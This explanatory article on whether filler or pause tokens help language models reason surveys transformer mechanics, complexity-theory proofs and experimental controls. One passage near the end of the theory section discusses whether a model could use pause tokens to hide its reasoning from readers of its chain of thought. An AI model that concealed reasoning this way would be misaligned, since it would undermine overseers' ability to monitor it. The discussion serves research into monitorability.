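# Does Extra Length Help Language Models Reason, or Only the Steps Written in It?

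## The two explanations and what an extra token adds

A large language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and continues it one token at a time. These models often answer a question better if they first write out reasoning steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers still disagree about why this helps.

One explanation is that written steps help because of the information in them. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can read it back and build on it. Another explanation is that the steps help by making the text longer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of processing for every token, so more text between the question and the answer means more processing before the answer, whatever the text contains. If only this extra processing mattered, a row of dots would help as much as written steps.

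Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested large open-weights models on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" A model can answer directly, answer after a row of dots that the experimenter has placed between the question and the space for the answer, or first write "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. 74 + 6 = 80." Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, compared the same three ways of answering. The dots are called filler tokens. They are the same for every question, so they contain no information about tungsten or carbon. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, got only about 21% of such questions right when it had to answer directly.

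### How a transformer processes the question

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer first turns the token at each position in the text into a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 in DeepSeek V3). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (61 in DeepSeek V3), each of which updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

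Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network works on each position separately. For attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may read from, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds in. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, write the two steps as follows, with v_k for the vector that enters the layer at position k and V_{1:k} for the vectors at positions 1 to k:

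a_k = LN( Attn(V_{1:k}, V_{1:k}, v_k) + v_k )

v′_k = LN( FF(a_k) + a_k )

Here Attn is attention, which takes its keys, values and query in that order, FF is the position-by-position network, and LN rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. The subscript 1:k matters most for filler. It means that position k can draw on itself and earlier positions, but never on later ones. For example, the model has no access to "carbon" at the position of "tungsten", which comes earlier, but it has access to both words at the position of "carbon".

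Later tokens can't change what the model computed at earlier positions, so the model stores the keys and values from every layer and reuses them at later positions instead of recomputing them. When the model produces "80", information from the question reaches the answer position only through these stored keys and values.

### What a blank token adds

When a model answers a question of K tokens directly, it computes K vectors in each layer before it has to start its answer. Goyal and colleagues call this limit arbitrary. It is odd because it ties the amount of processing to the question's length, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

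If M dots follow the question, each dot gets its own pass through all L layers, so the model computes K + M vectors per layer instead of K. A dot carries no information about the question, but the vector at its position can, because attention lets it draw on the question. The vectors at different dots can also differ, because the model encodes each token's position and each dot can draw on the dots before it. So the model could look up tungsten's number at one dot and carbon's at another, leaving only the addition for the answer position.

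Pfau and colleagues describe a cleaner case of such a division of labour. In their puzzle, the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with sums wrapping round at 10. In one layer, the model can use each dot to add a different pair of items. In the next, it can check whether any third item in the list brings a pair's total to zero.

The dots cannot lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another. Information moves from one position to a later one only through attention, and each use of attention takes it up a layer, so the number of layers limits the length of the chain, however many dots there are. Suppose the tungsten question takes 20 tokens and the experimenter adds 50 dots. In a 61-layer model, the number of updates, one per position per layer, rises from 1,220 to 4,270, but the longest chain of dependent layers stays at 61. Goyal and colleagues call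 the number of parallel computations the width and the number of sequential layers the depth, so the dots add width but not depth.

Counting layers is a little crude, since attention has to add up numbers from many positions, and a longer text makes that sum longer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the elementary operations that must run one after another. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also treats this growth as a minor issue for standard models, because it is only logarithmic.

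Where the filler appears also matters. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that at the answer position the model reads the results from the filler's keys and values. The commenter concluded that filler at the very start of a prompt should not help, because the model has no question to work on yet. Brauer and colleagues tried filler before the question and saw no gain on their tasks.

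### What a written token adds

A token that the model writes itself gives the same extra width and also lets the model reuse a result from its later layers. The vector at the top of the stack determines the token, which then goes in at the bottom of the stack at the next position. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only way a result from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones. Once the model has written "74", its next pass can start with that number instead of using layers to find it.

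With M written tokens, the chain of dependent steps can therefore grow to roughly M·L layers, as Goyal and colleagues note. For 50 tokens and 61 layers, that is about 3,050 layers, compared with 61 when the tokens are dots. *CoTFormer* (2023) compares this to applying the same model repeatedly, much like a deeper model that reuses its weights, except that each new written token can also attend directly to the earlier ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, with enough written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can in principle solve problems it cannot solve when it answers directly.

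Whether a task needs width or depth depends on how many of its steps rely on earlier results. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) gives the example of summing every pair in a list, which needs width because no sum depends on another. Choosing a chess move needs depth because the value of a move depends on the replies to it. The tungsten question needs very little depth, since the model can look up both numbers in parallel and then add them. Asking instead for the last letter of the element whose atomic number is that sum adds two sequential steps, because the model must then identify mercury and find its last letter, "y".

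Cheng and Van Durme estimate that a task of D dependent steps takes about D/L extra tokens, since each token saves the work of L layers for the next pass to continue. This is optimistic for ordinary text, because they had in mind a method that feeds a whole vector back into the model, whereas a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer. That is easily enough for a number like 74, but a half-finished plan may need many tokens or may be impossible to put into words.

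Adding depth also takes more time than adding width. Cheng and Van Durme timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A direct answer took 0.33 seconds on average. They had also trained the model to use blank filler tokens, called pause tokens. Adding these at a tenth of the length of a written solution raised the average to 0.37 seconds. When the model instead had to generate about the same number of vectors one after another, the average was 0.78 seconds. The hardware can process pause tokens in parallel, but each generated vector has to wait for the one before it.

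Whether extra tokens are blank or meaningful is a separate question from whether the model writes them or receives them in the prompt. A model can write its own dots. Each dot then feeds back from the last layer to the first as usual, but it is no use as an intermediate result. An experimenter can also paste the finished steps into the prompt. The model then has "74" and "6" available without having done the serial work of producing them, and it processes the pasted text in parallel, as it would dots in the prompt.

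### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the computation explanation, extra tokens help because the model does more processing of the question at their positions. According to the content explanation, they help because of the information and steps written in them. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call these the forward-pass-computation hypothesis and the semantic-trace hypothesis. They describe the first as more *serial* computation, even for text supplied from outside. That is too strong for supplied text, which adds only parallel computation. An experiment with fixed dots therefore tests whether more parallel computation helps, and doesn't show what a longer serial chain would do.

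Extra tokens can also raise a score because language models are sensitive to the wording and layout of a prompt, and even a row of dots changes both. On this prompt-effect explanation, the tokens shift the model's general state or behaviour without any processing of the particular question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found signs of this in both drops and gains in accuracy. When they added lists of animals or fruits as filler to multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the falls coincided with the model abandoning the short answer format and producing long outputs. They described this as a shift in the model's "behavioral mode". They found stronger evidence in Qwen3-235B, where filler raised accuracy on multiplication with no worked examples in the prompt. The gain survived even when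 they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so the filler could not have helped to work out the question. This is one model in one setting, and similar masking experiments on other tasks and fillers did not point to a single mechanism, but it shows that a gain from filler does not prove hidden reasoning.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the experimenter changes the text but keeps its length the same. Wrong text means steps that contain a mistake, such as "Carbon is 7. 74 + 7 = 81." Each row gives the prediction if only that explanation applied.

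| Explanation | Blank text | Relevant, correct text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Accuracy rises, if the model can use the positions | Rises about as much as with blank text | Rises about as much as with blank text; the answer can still be 80 |
| Content | No change from a direct answer | Rises | No gain, or a loss; the answer tends to follow the mistake, to 81 |
| Prompt effect | Rises or falls with the kind of filler, even if the filler positions cannot read the question | Rises if the style of the text prompts better behaviour | About the same as correct text in the same style |

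The condition in the first cell matters because a model may not have learned to use extra positions. Goyal and colleagues considered it quite possible that a model would skip over blank tokens, or that the blank tokens would drown out the useful ones. The earliest test with dots, in 2023, found no gain. This is evidence that those particular models did not use the extra positions, but it does not show that transformers are unable to use them.

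The benefit of written steps is harder to assign to one explanation. When the model writes "74" and continues from there, it does more computation, but that computation helps only because the token is "74". Replacing the steps with dots removes both the content and the serial chain, so we can't tell which loss caused a drop in accuracy. Pasting in correct steps from elsewhere restores the content without the model's own chain, which helps somewhat in separating the two. Wang and Reid still warn that it may be hard to distinguish useful prose from useful computation using a model's answers alone.

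The three explanations can all be true at once. A model might look up 74 at one of the dots, also respond to the dots as a cue about the format, and do better still with the number written out. Wang and Reid concluded from their experiments that neither pure computation nor pure content fits the results. The remaining question is how much of the uplift (the gain in percentage points over the same model on the same questions without the added tokens) comes from each source. The split can differ between models and tasks, so a result for the 34-million-parameter model that Pfau and colleagues trained on number puzzles may not hold for DeepSeek V3 adding up atomic numbers.

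## What proofs say extra positions can and cannot do

Theorists have proved results about which problems a transformer could solve with blank positions, called padding, and which it could solve with written steps. Padding contains no information, and wording effects play no part in a proof, so if padding lets a transformer solve more problems, the extra computation must be the reason. These results show how much extra computation could explain.

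The proofs concern what models with a fixed number of layers can do as the question length n grows. Limits appear only when n can keep growing, because a large enough model could store the answer to every question up to any fixed length.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in some bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

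TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. The circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Using threshold gates instead, which output 1 if the number of 1s passes a set threshold, gives the same class.

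London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use parity as their test problem, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Two layers of threshold gates can solve it. For a string of n bits, the first layer has n gates, and gate j outputs 1 if the string contains at least j ones. For the string 10110, which has three 1s, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these outputs (1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0) and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 gates in the first layer but still only two layers. Parity is therefore in TC⁰, which also contains nontrivial problems such as multiplying and dividing long numbers.

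A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Each layer multiplies, exponentiates and divides numbers, and adds them up across positions. The sum is the demanding part because longer text gives it more terms, but threshold gates can compute it in a fixed depth. A circuit can therefore compute one layer in a fixed depth and 61 layers in 61 times that depth, which still doesn't grow with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in 2023 for transformers that store each number in about log n bits, where n is the length of the text.

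Pfau and colleagues pointed out that the same argument applies to padding. Suppose the circuit for a text of n tokens has n³ gates, and someone appends n² blanks. The text now has n + n² tokens, so the circuit needs (n + n²)³ gates. For n = 10, the number of gates rises from 1,000 to about 1.3 million, but (n + n²)³ grows only about as fast as n⁶, which is a fixed power of n. A polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so the number of gates stays polynomial for any polynomial number of blanks. The blanks add no layers, so the depth does not change, and the padded transformer stays in TC⁰. The argument fails only if the number of blanks grows faster than every polynomial, as 2ⁿ does. At that rate, a question of 100 tokens would need more than 10³⁰ blanks.

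### How blanks serve as storage

Despite this ceiling, padding could still help with problems inside TC⁰, and there is good reason to expect that it does. Attention compares positions in pairs, so the parallel work an unpadded transformer can do grows only with n², as Svete, Merrill and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026). A list of ten items has 100 ordered pairs but 1,000 ordered triples, and in a long list the triples far outnumber the comparisons attention can make in a few layers.

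Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the problems in TC⁰. Recognising a problem means giving the right yes-or-no answer for inputs of every length. Pfau and colleagues had left open whether padding could let transformers recognise every problem in TC⁰.

The proof treats each problem as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. If the formula has k variables, the transformer gets nᵏ blanks, one for every combination of values. For example, take a list of ten digits and this question: for every item i, is there an item j and an item k such that the three add up to a multiple of 10? (For simplicity, the same item may count more than once.) Three variables with ten possible values each give 10³ = 1,000 combinations, so the transformer needs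 1,000 blanks. If the items are numbered from 0 to 9 and the blanks from 000 to 999, blank 472 can stand for i = 4, j = 7 and k = 2. The model then proceeds as follows:

1. At each blank, it computes the values of i, j and k from the blank's position, using division with remainder.
2. It uses attention to fetch the three items and checks whether they add up to a multiple of 10. Blank 472 now stores "true" or "false" for items 4, 7 and 2.
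3. To resolve "there is an item k", it averages the stored results over the ten blanks with the same i and j, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For blank 472, these are blanks 470 to 479. A single true result gives an average of 0.1, so the model stores "true" if the average is above 0.05.
4. To resolve "there is an item j", it averages the new results over the blanks with the same i and k (402, 412 and so on up to 492) and uses the same threshold.
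5. To resolve "for every item i", it averages over blanks 072, 172 and so on up to 972. All ten must be true, so the threshold is now 0.95.

Every blank now stores the final answer, and the answer position can read it from any of them. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula's parts are nested, not on the length of the list. A list of 20 items would need 8,000 blanks but the same number of layers.

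"There is" and "for every" are not enough to express every problem in TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal add a phrase meaning "for more than half of all pairs of positions". The model evaluates it in the same way, by averaging over the 100 blanks for the different pairs and comparing the result with 0.5. Mix Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that formulas with this phrase express exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰, the version of the class in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Each of these problems therefore has a formula with some number k of variables, and nᵏ blanks (up to a constant factor) are enough to evaluate it.

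The steps above ignore the fact that attention in ordinary language models can't reach later positions. The computation at blank 472, for example, requires the result from blank 479. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by repeating the whole block of positions once for each layer, so that each copy can read the one before it. A construction with eight layers would then need about 8,000 blanks instead of 1,000.

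Padding can also get around this restriction on ordinary questions, because every blank after the question has access to the whole question. London and Kanade suspect that this explains some of the gains researchers have seen in practice.

### Whether padding strictly adds power

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows what a transformer can do with padding, but not that the same transformer would fail without it. London and Kanade did prove that transformers can do some things with padding that they can't do without it, but the proof depends on the transformer's precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number.

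With constant precision, the number of bits used to store each value stays the same however long the text is. With logarithmic precision, it grows slowly, to about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. With a fixed number of bits, a model can't keep an accurate count as the text grows without limit, so constant-precision transformers are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. Like TC⁰ circuits, AC⁰ circuits have fixed depth and polynomial size, but they use only AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is in TC⁰ but outside AC⁰.

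London and Kanade proved that constant-precision transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. The vectors grow in proportion to log n so that the model can tell all the positions apart. Their construction simulates a circuit using one pause token for each gate and one for each wire, with position encodings that specify which gates connect to which. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. The first copies the current values onto the wires, and the second combines them at the gates.

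Without pause tokens, such a transformer can solve only some of these problems. It does a limited amount of computation on a text of n tokens, so a circuit whose size is a fixed power of n can simulate it. Some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits, so the transformer can't solve them. Pause tokens therefore strictly increase the set of problems the transformer can solve, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

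However, the proof allows a different set of weights for every input length. London and Kanade also considered transformers whose weights for every length come from one simple procedure. For these, they proved a gain only when comparing transformers with the same number of layers, and only with a quasi-polynomial number of pause tokens, such as 2 to the power (log₂ n)². For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ pause tokens, while n³ would be about a billion.

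For logarithmic precision, London and Kanade proved that transformers with pause tokens match TC⁰, but they could not prove that transformers without them are less expressive. That would have required a problem in TC⁰ that provably needs a larger circuit than the one equivalent to an unpadded transformer. A circuit that simulates attention between all tokens has at least about n² wires, while the best lower bounds available to them for TC⁰ were only slightly above n. The gap in expressive power at this precision is therefore a conjecture, though a very plausible one given the n² cap on attention.

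Svete and colleagues checked how much such results depend on the details of the model. With polynomial padding, constant precision gives AC⁰ and growing precision gives TC⁰, however long the vectors are, as long as each has enough bits to tell the positions apart. For 100,000 tokens that takes about 17 bits, and DeepSeek V3's vectors have far more. This suggests that longer vectors would not change what padding makes possible in principle, but more layers would.

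### Blanks cannot replace layers

London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens cannot fully substitute for layers in a constant-precision transformer. For any number of layers, there is a larger number that lets the transformer solve more problems, even if both versions can use any polynomial number of pause tokens. The proof builds on Håstad's 1986 result that some problems become too hard for AC⁰ circuits if they lose a single layer.

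A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before answering, which adds depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of repeats grows like (log n)ᵈ, where n is the input length, then looped transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognise exactly the problems in TCᵈ. These are the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve when their depth also grows like (log n)ᵈ. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, so d = 1 corresponds to about 10 repeats and d = 2 to about 100.

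The repeats and the blanks work together when a model checks whether a route connects two points in a network. For a network of n points, the model can use about n³ blanks, one for each combination of a start, an end and a point in between, so that it can check all the combinations at once. In each repeat, it marks two points as connected if it has already connected both of them to some third point. It starts with routes of one link, and each repeat doubles the maximum length, so ten repeats cover routes of up to 1,024 links.

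Merrill and Sabharwal used the route-finding problem to prove their general theorem. Route-finding is "complete" for a class called NL, which means that a simple translation turns any other problem in NL into a route-finding problem. Padding gives the transformer enough room to carry out the translation, and the repeated layers then solve the translated problem. They applied the same method to evaluating a given threshold circuit, a problem that is complete for TCᵈ.

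The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related construction by Saunshi and colleagues. The construction repeats a block m times to reproduce the output of m written reasoning steps, provided the steps involve no random choices. But it also uses m extra positions, longer vectors and more attention heads, so Le and colleagues caution against attributing its power to the repeats alone.

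### What written steps make possible

Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, and the model must work out where each cup ends up. Each shuffle is a permutation, so theorists call this problem permutation composition. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle, each step is easy because it needs only the last written order and the next shuffle. A thousand shuffles take a thousand such steps but no additional layers.

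With blanks, the model can't write anything down, but it can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel, first in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on. For 1,024 shuffles this takes only ten rounds, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

Pfau and colleagues state that transformers can't compose permutations without written reasoning, even with filler. This depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows like log n, and composing permutations of five items is one of its hardest problems. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, some fixed-depth circuit could compose these permutations. Most theorists expect the conjecture to be true, but nobody has proved it.

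Feng and colleagues (2023) and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that, under standard conjectures, a long enough chain of thought lets transformers solve problems outside TC⁰. Li and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can evaluate a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. Each gate needs only outputs that are already in the text, so the circuit can be as deep as the chain is long. London and Kanade summarise that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, at both constant and logarithmic precision.

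A short chain may add much less. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a constant-precision transformer stays within AC⁰ even if it writes roughly log n reasoning steps, or around ten for an input of 1,000 tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as a chain of thought in which every token has to be a blank. A model that can choose its tokens is therefore at least as powerful as one that can't. With logarithmic precision, it is strictly more powerful if TC⁰ is smaller than P, which is conjectured but not proven. With constant precision, it is known to be strictly more powerful, because parity is outside AC⁰. No polynomial number of blanks is enough to solve parity, but a model can solve it by writing after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

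Written tokens add power because they record results that later steps can use. So an explanation based only on extra computation can't be right for serial problems if it treats all tokens as interchangeable, though it could be right for parallel ones.

### From possible weights to trained models

A proof that transformers can solve a problem shows that some choice of weights would work. A proof that they can't rules out every choice of weights, so it applies to any trained model that meets its assumptions. Those assumptions include questions of unlimited length, so the second kind of proof may be less useful for judging real models than it seems.

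London and Kanade cite a 2023 proof by Liu and colleagues that a depth of order log n is enough to imitate any finite-state machine. This covers the five cups, which a machine with only 120 states can track. Even if each round of combining shuffles took two layers, a 61-layer model could fit 30 rounds, enough for about a billion shuffles. So if DeepSeek V3 lost track after 20 shuffles when answering directly, the limits of TC⁰ would not explain it. A more likely reason would be that training had not produced the parallel method.

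The proofs that padding helps rely on large numbers of blanks. With three variables, the construction needs at least 8,000 blanks for a 20-token question and a billion for a 1,000-token document. The earlier example added only 50 dots to a 20-token question. A few dots might still help a real model, since the theorems don't show that a task needs all those blanks. But the theorems don't predict a gain from 50 dots either, and London and Kanade note that pause tokens may have to outnumber input tokens by orders of magnitude.

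The proofs also simplify how attention works. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention averages equally over only the best-matching positions, whereas the softmax attention used in real models gives every position some weight. A trained model can approximate their version for a given length, but the approximation fails on longer texts. Svete and colleagues showed that the padding results also hold for softmax if the sharpness of attention can depend on the length of the input.

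Precision is harder to match to practice. Real models typically round the numbers in their vectors to 16 or even 8 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that such rounding can break constructions designed for logarithmic precision, sometimes on short texts and even with 32 bits. It gives alternative constructions for written reasoning that use softmax and have layer counts and vector lengths that grow slowly with the text. A common 16-bit format is precise enough for these up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so the case for written steps does not depend on unrealistically precise arithmetic.

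None of these theorems proves that training would find the right weights. In London and Kanade's construction, the position encodings specify all of the circuit's wiring, and nothing guarantees that ordinary training would produce such encodings. When they trained small transformers on parity, the models learned to use pause tokens only with extra training targets at the pause positions.

London and Kanade also considered whether a model could use pause tokens to hide its reasoning, and judged the risk to be limited. One of their reasons is that pause tokens help only with parallel problems. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a model with dozens of layers can already carry out a fairly long serial computation before it writes anything. Their other reason is that the reasoning in training data is mostly sequential, so models have little opportunity to learn to spread work across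 pause tokens, but this is a prediction about training that only experiments can test.

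## Controls that separate length from content

The simplest way to test filler is to give a model the same questions with and without a row of dots and compare the scores. A higher score with dots may mean that the model used them to process the question, but it may also be a prompt effect, since even tiny changes in layout can affect scores. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when the space before the answer letter was a separate token, and 63.9% on the same questions when the space and the letter formed one token. That difference of 2.4 points is nearly as large as the three points that DeepSeek V3 gained from 50 dots on questions like the tungsten one.

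A fair test therefore needs controls, each of which removes a rival explanation for the gain.

### The same filler at the same length

The filler has to be the same for every question. If an experimenter added fresh random numbers to each question, some would happen to be useful, such as 74 (tungsten's atomic number) or 80 (the sum of tungsten's and carbon's) in a question about those two elements. Baherwani and colleagues therefore kept even their "random" sequences fixed across all problems. The number of filler tokens should be fixed too. If each written solution were replaced with an equally long row of dots, the number of dots would reveal the solution's length to the model.

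A fixed sequence has no content specific to the question, so such content can't explain any improvement. The sequence can still contain tokens that happen to be useful. Counting to 100, for example, includes 74, 6 and 80, although nothing marks them as relevant to a question about tungsten. Dots contain no numbers, so comparing dots with counting is a simple way to check whether those tokens help.

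The comparison also has to match lengths in the model's own tokens, because word and character counts are poor guides to how many positions the model processes. Otherwise one text might help more than another only because it is longer. Baherwani and colleagues adjusted the number of words in each filler so that all the fillers had roughly the same number of tokens for the model they were testing. Counting from 1 to 100 took about 200 tokens.

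Brauer and colleagues instead counted the dots or numbers they added. In their prompts, a dot took one token, but a number such as 5 took two. In one of their comparisons, Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, wrote its own filler before solving small systems of equations. It got 39.2% right with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 numbers. The numbers probably took about twice as many tokens, so the difference could come from either the length or the kind of filler.

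### Worked examples and kinds of filler

Prompts in these experiments usually begin with a few example questions, each followed by only its answer, to show the model that it should answer at once. Even without filler, adding ten such examples raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on Baherwani and colleagues' four-digit multiplications from 0% to 90.6%. If the prompts with filler had more or better examples than the prompts without it, the examples could account for the whole gain. Every condition should therefore use the same example questions and answers.

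The worked examples in the filler condition usually contain filler too, so the two prompts differ in more than the text after the final question. The examples also change how a model responds to filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication with Qwen3-235B. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when there were two. Perhaps the examples show the model that a short answer follows the filler.

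Brauer and colleagues argue that the examples can't explain the gain, because the examples have the same structure in every condition while the gain varies with the type, length and position of the filler. This is a good argument that the structure of the examples isn't the cause, but it is weaker against the possibility that a particular filler, repeated in each example, works as a cue.

Testing several kinds of filler shows whether a gain depends on the properties of one particular token. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. The model got 45% right without filler, 51% after counting to 300, 50% after repeated dots and 51% after 300 words of lorem ipsum (mock Latin placeholder text). These fillers have little in common apart from being long and irrelevant, so a special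 property of counting is unlikely to explain the gain.

Similar gains from different fillers fit the computation explanation but don't prove it, because any long irrelevant text might shift the model's behaviour in the same way. Unequal gains are also ambiguous. Brauer and colleagues found that jumbled numbers or letters led to scores about 10 points lower than the same tokens in order, a difference that the number of positions can't explain. Jumbled text may put the model into a worse general state or make the extra positions harder to use.

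Testing many fillers also makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance. Even if none of 17 fillers had a real effect, the best could easily score about two points higher than no filler on 1,000 questions. Baherwani and colleagues therefore gave more weight to effects that appeared in several settings than to any single comparison.

### Filler before the question

The placement control puts the same filler before the question instead of after it. This adds a similar amount of processing, but the filler positions can't use information from a question that comes later. With 50 dots before the question, the model computes exactly the same vectors at the dots whether the question is about tungsten or iron.

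When filler dots come before the question, the model can still use the vectors it computed for them as it processes the question and the answer, so the dots may change what it answers. But those vectors can't contain any work on the question, so any gain from them has to be a prompt effect. If filler helps only when it comes after the question, its mere presence in the prompt can't explain the gain.

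Baherwani and colleagues ran this comparison on Claude Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" as filler. The model also solved nested arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, such as additions and remainders.

| Condition | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% (+8.9) | 52.5% (+6.7) |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% (+1.6) | 44.2% (−1.6) |

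The two small changes from filler before the question have opposite signs. Each is about the size of the standard error for a single score on 1,000 questions, as one would expect if this filler had no effect. The gains from filler after the question are several times larger. Brauer and colleagues also saw no gain from filler before the question.

The placement result for Opus 4.5 makes question-specific processing the most likely explanation for the gain, but doesn't measure how much of the gain it accounts for. Subtracting 1.6 from 8.9 and crediting the remaining 7.3 points to processing of the question would assume that filler has the same prompt effect wherever it is placed. Filler right before the answer might well have a different prompt effect from filler farther away. This is a real concern because, with Qwen3-235B, filler after the question helped even when the filler positions couldn't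 draw on the question.

One set of experiments seems to show the opposite pattern. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) added rows of slashes to prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Slashes between the general instructions and the question raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy fell to 69.6% when the slashes were at the start of the prompt and to 51.2% when they were at a random position. It was zero when they were at the end of the input, because the model kept writing slashes.

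These models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, so the slashes could have helped by changing the written solution. The gain is also small (13 problems out of 500), and Shi and colleagues picked the best-performing length for each symbol. Question marks did not improve accuracy even at their best length, where it was 69.6%.

Shi and colleagues explain their result as a kind of prompt effect. They argue that the slashes slightly shift the model's attention in the first layer, which leaves fewer of that layer's internal values close to zero. When they shifted these values directly, without adding tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 73.4%. This is some evidence that meaningless text before a question can help through a general shift, at least when the model goes on to reason in writing. The results for Opus 4.5 don't conflict with this, because that model had to answer directly.

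Putting the label "Answer:" after the filler fixes the zero accuracy seen when the input ends in filler. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, compared filler before and after this label, and accuracy was much worse when the filler came after it. A long run of blanks makes another blank the most likely next token, but ending the input with "Answer:" makes an answer likely. The usual order is therefore question, filler, label and answer.

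### Hints and promises

Many prompts mention the filler. Greenblatt told the model to expect counting "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". A sentence like this might raise accuracy even without the filler, by suggesting that the problem is hard or that the answer should be right.

One check is to remove the hint and keep the filler. Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 gained 9.0 points on multiplication without the hint and 8.9 with it. On nested arithmetic, the gains were 5.9 and 6.7. The reverse check is to keep the hint and remove the filler. Greenblatt tried both checks on the competition problems after a reader of his post suggested that the wording might explain the gain. He also tried a version that described the filler as a distraction.

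| Prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 | Counting to 300 present? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | No | 45.2% |
| Hint promising filler | No | 45.8% |
| Hint promising filler | Yes | 51.1% |
| No hint | Yes | 50.4% |
| Hint calling the filler "distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1% |

The empty promise made a difference of about five problems out of 907, and calling the filler a distraction did no harm, so the hint clearly isn't what helps. The filler itself could still act as a cue, and changing the surrounding instructions can't rule that out.

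### When the model writes out its reasoning anyway

These experiments compare direct answers, so the model must not write any reasoning. Models don't always comply, especially on harder problems, and every way of scoring the answers that contain reasoning distorts the comparison. Keeping them credits the filler with gains that came from written reasoning. Marking them all wrong makes the filler look worse than it is. Discarding them biases the sample, because harder problems are dropped more often.

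Suppose a model can answer 90% of 500 easy questions and 30% of 500 hard ones correctly without written reasoning, which is 60% overall. Suppose also that filler doesn't help, but that the model writes reasoning instead of filler on 100 of the easy questions and 400 of the hard ones. If the experimenter discards those answers, 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones remain. The model gets 360 and 30 of them right, or 78%. The 18-point rise is a selection effect, caused entirely by removing more hard questions than easy ones.

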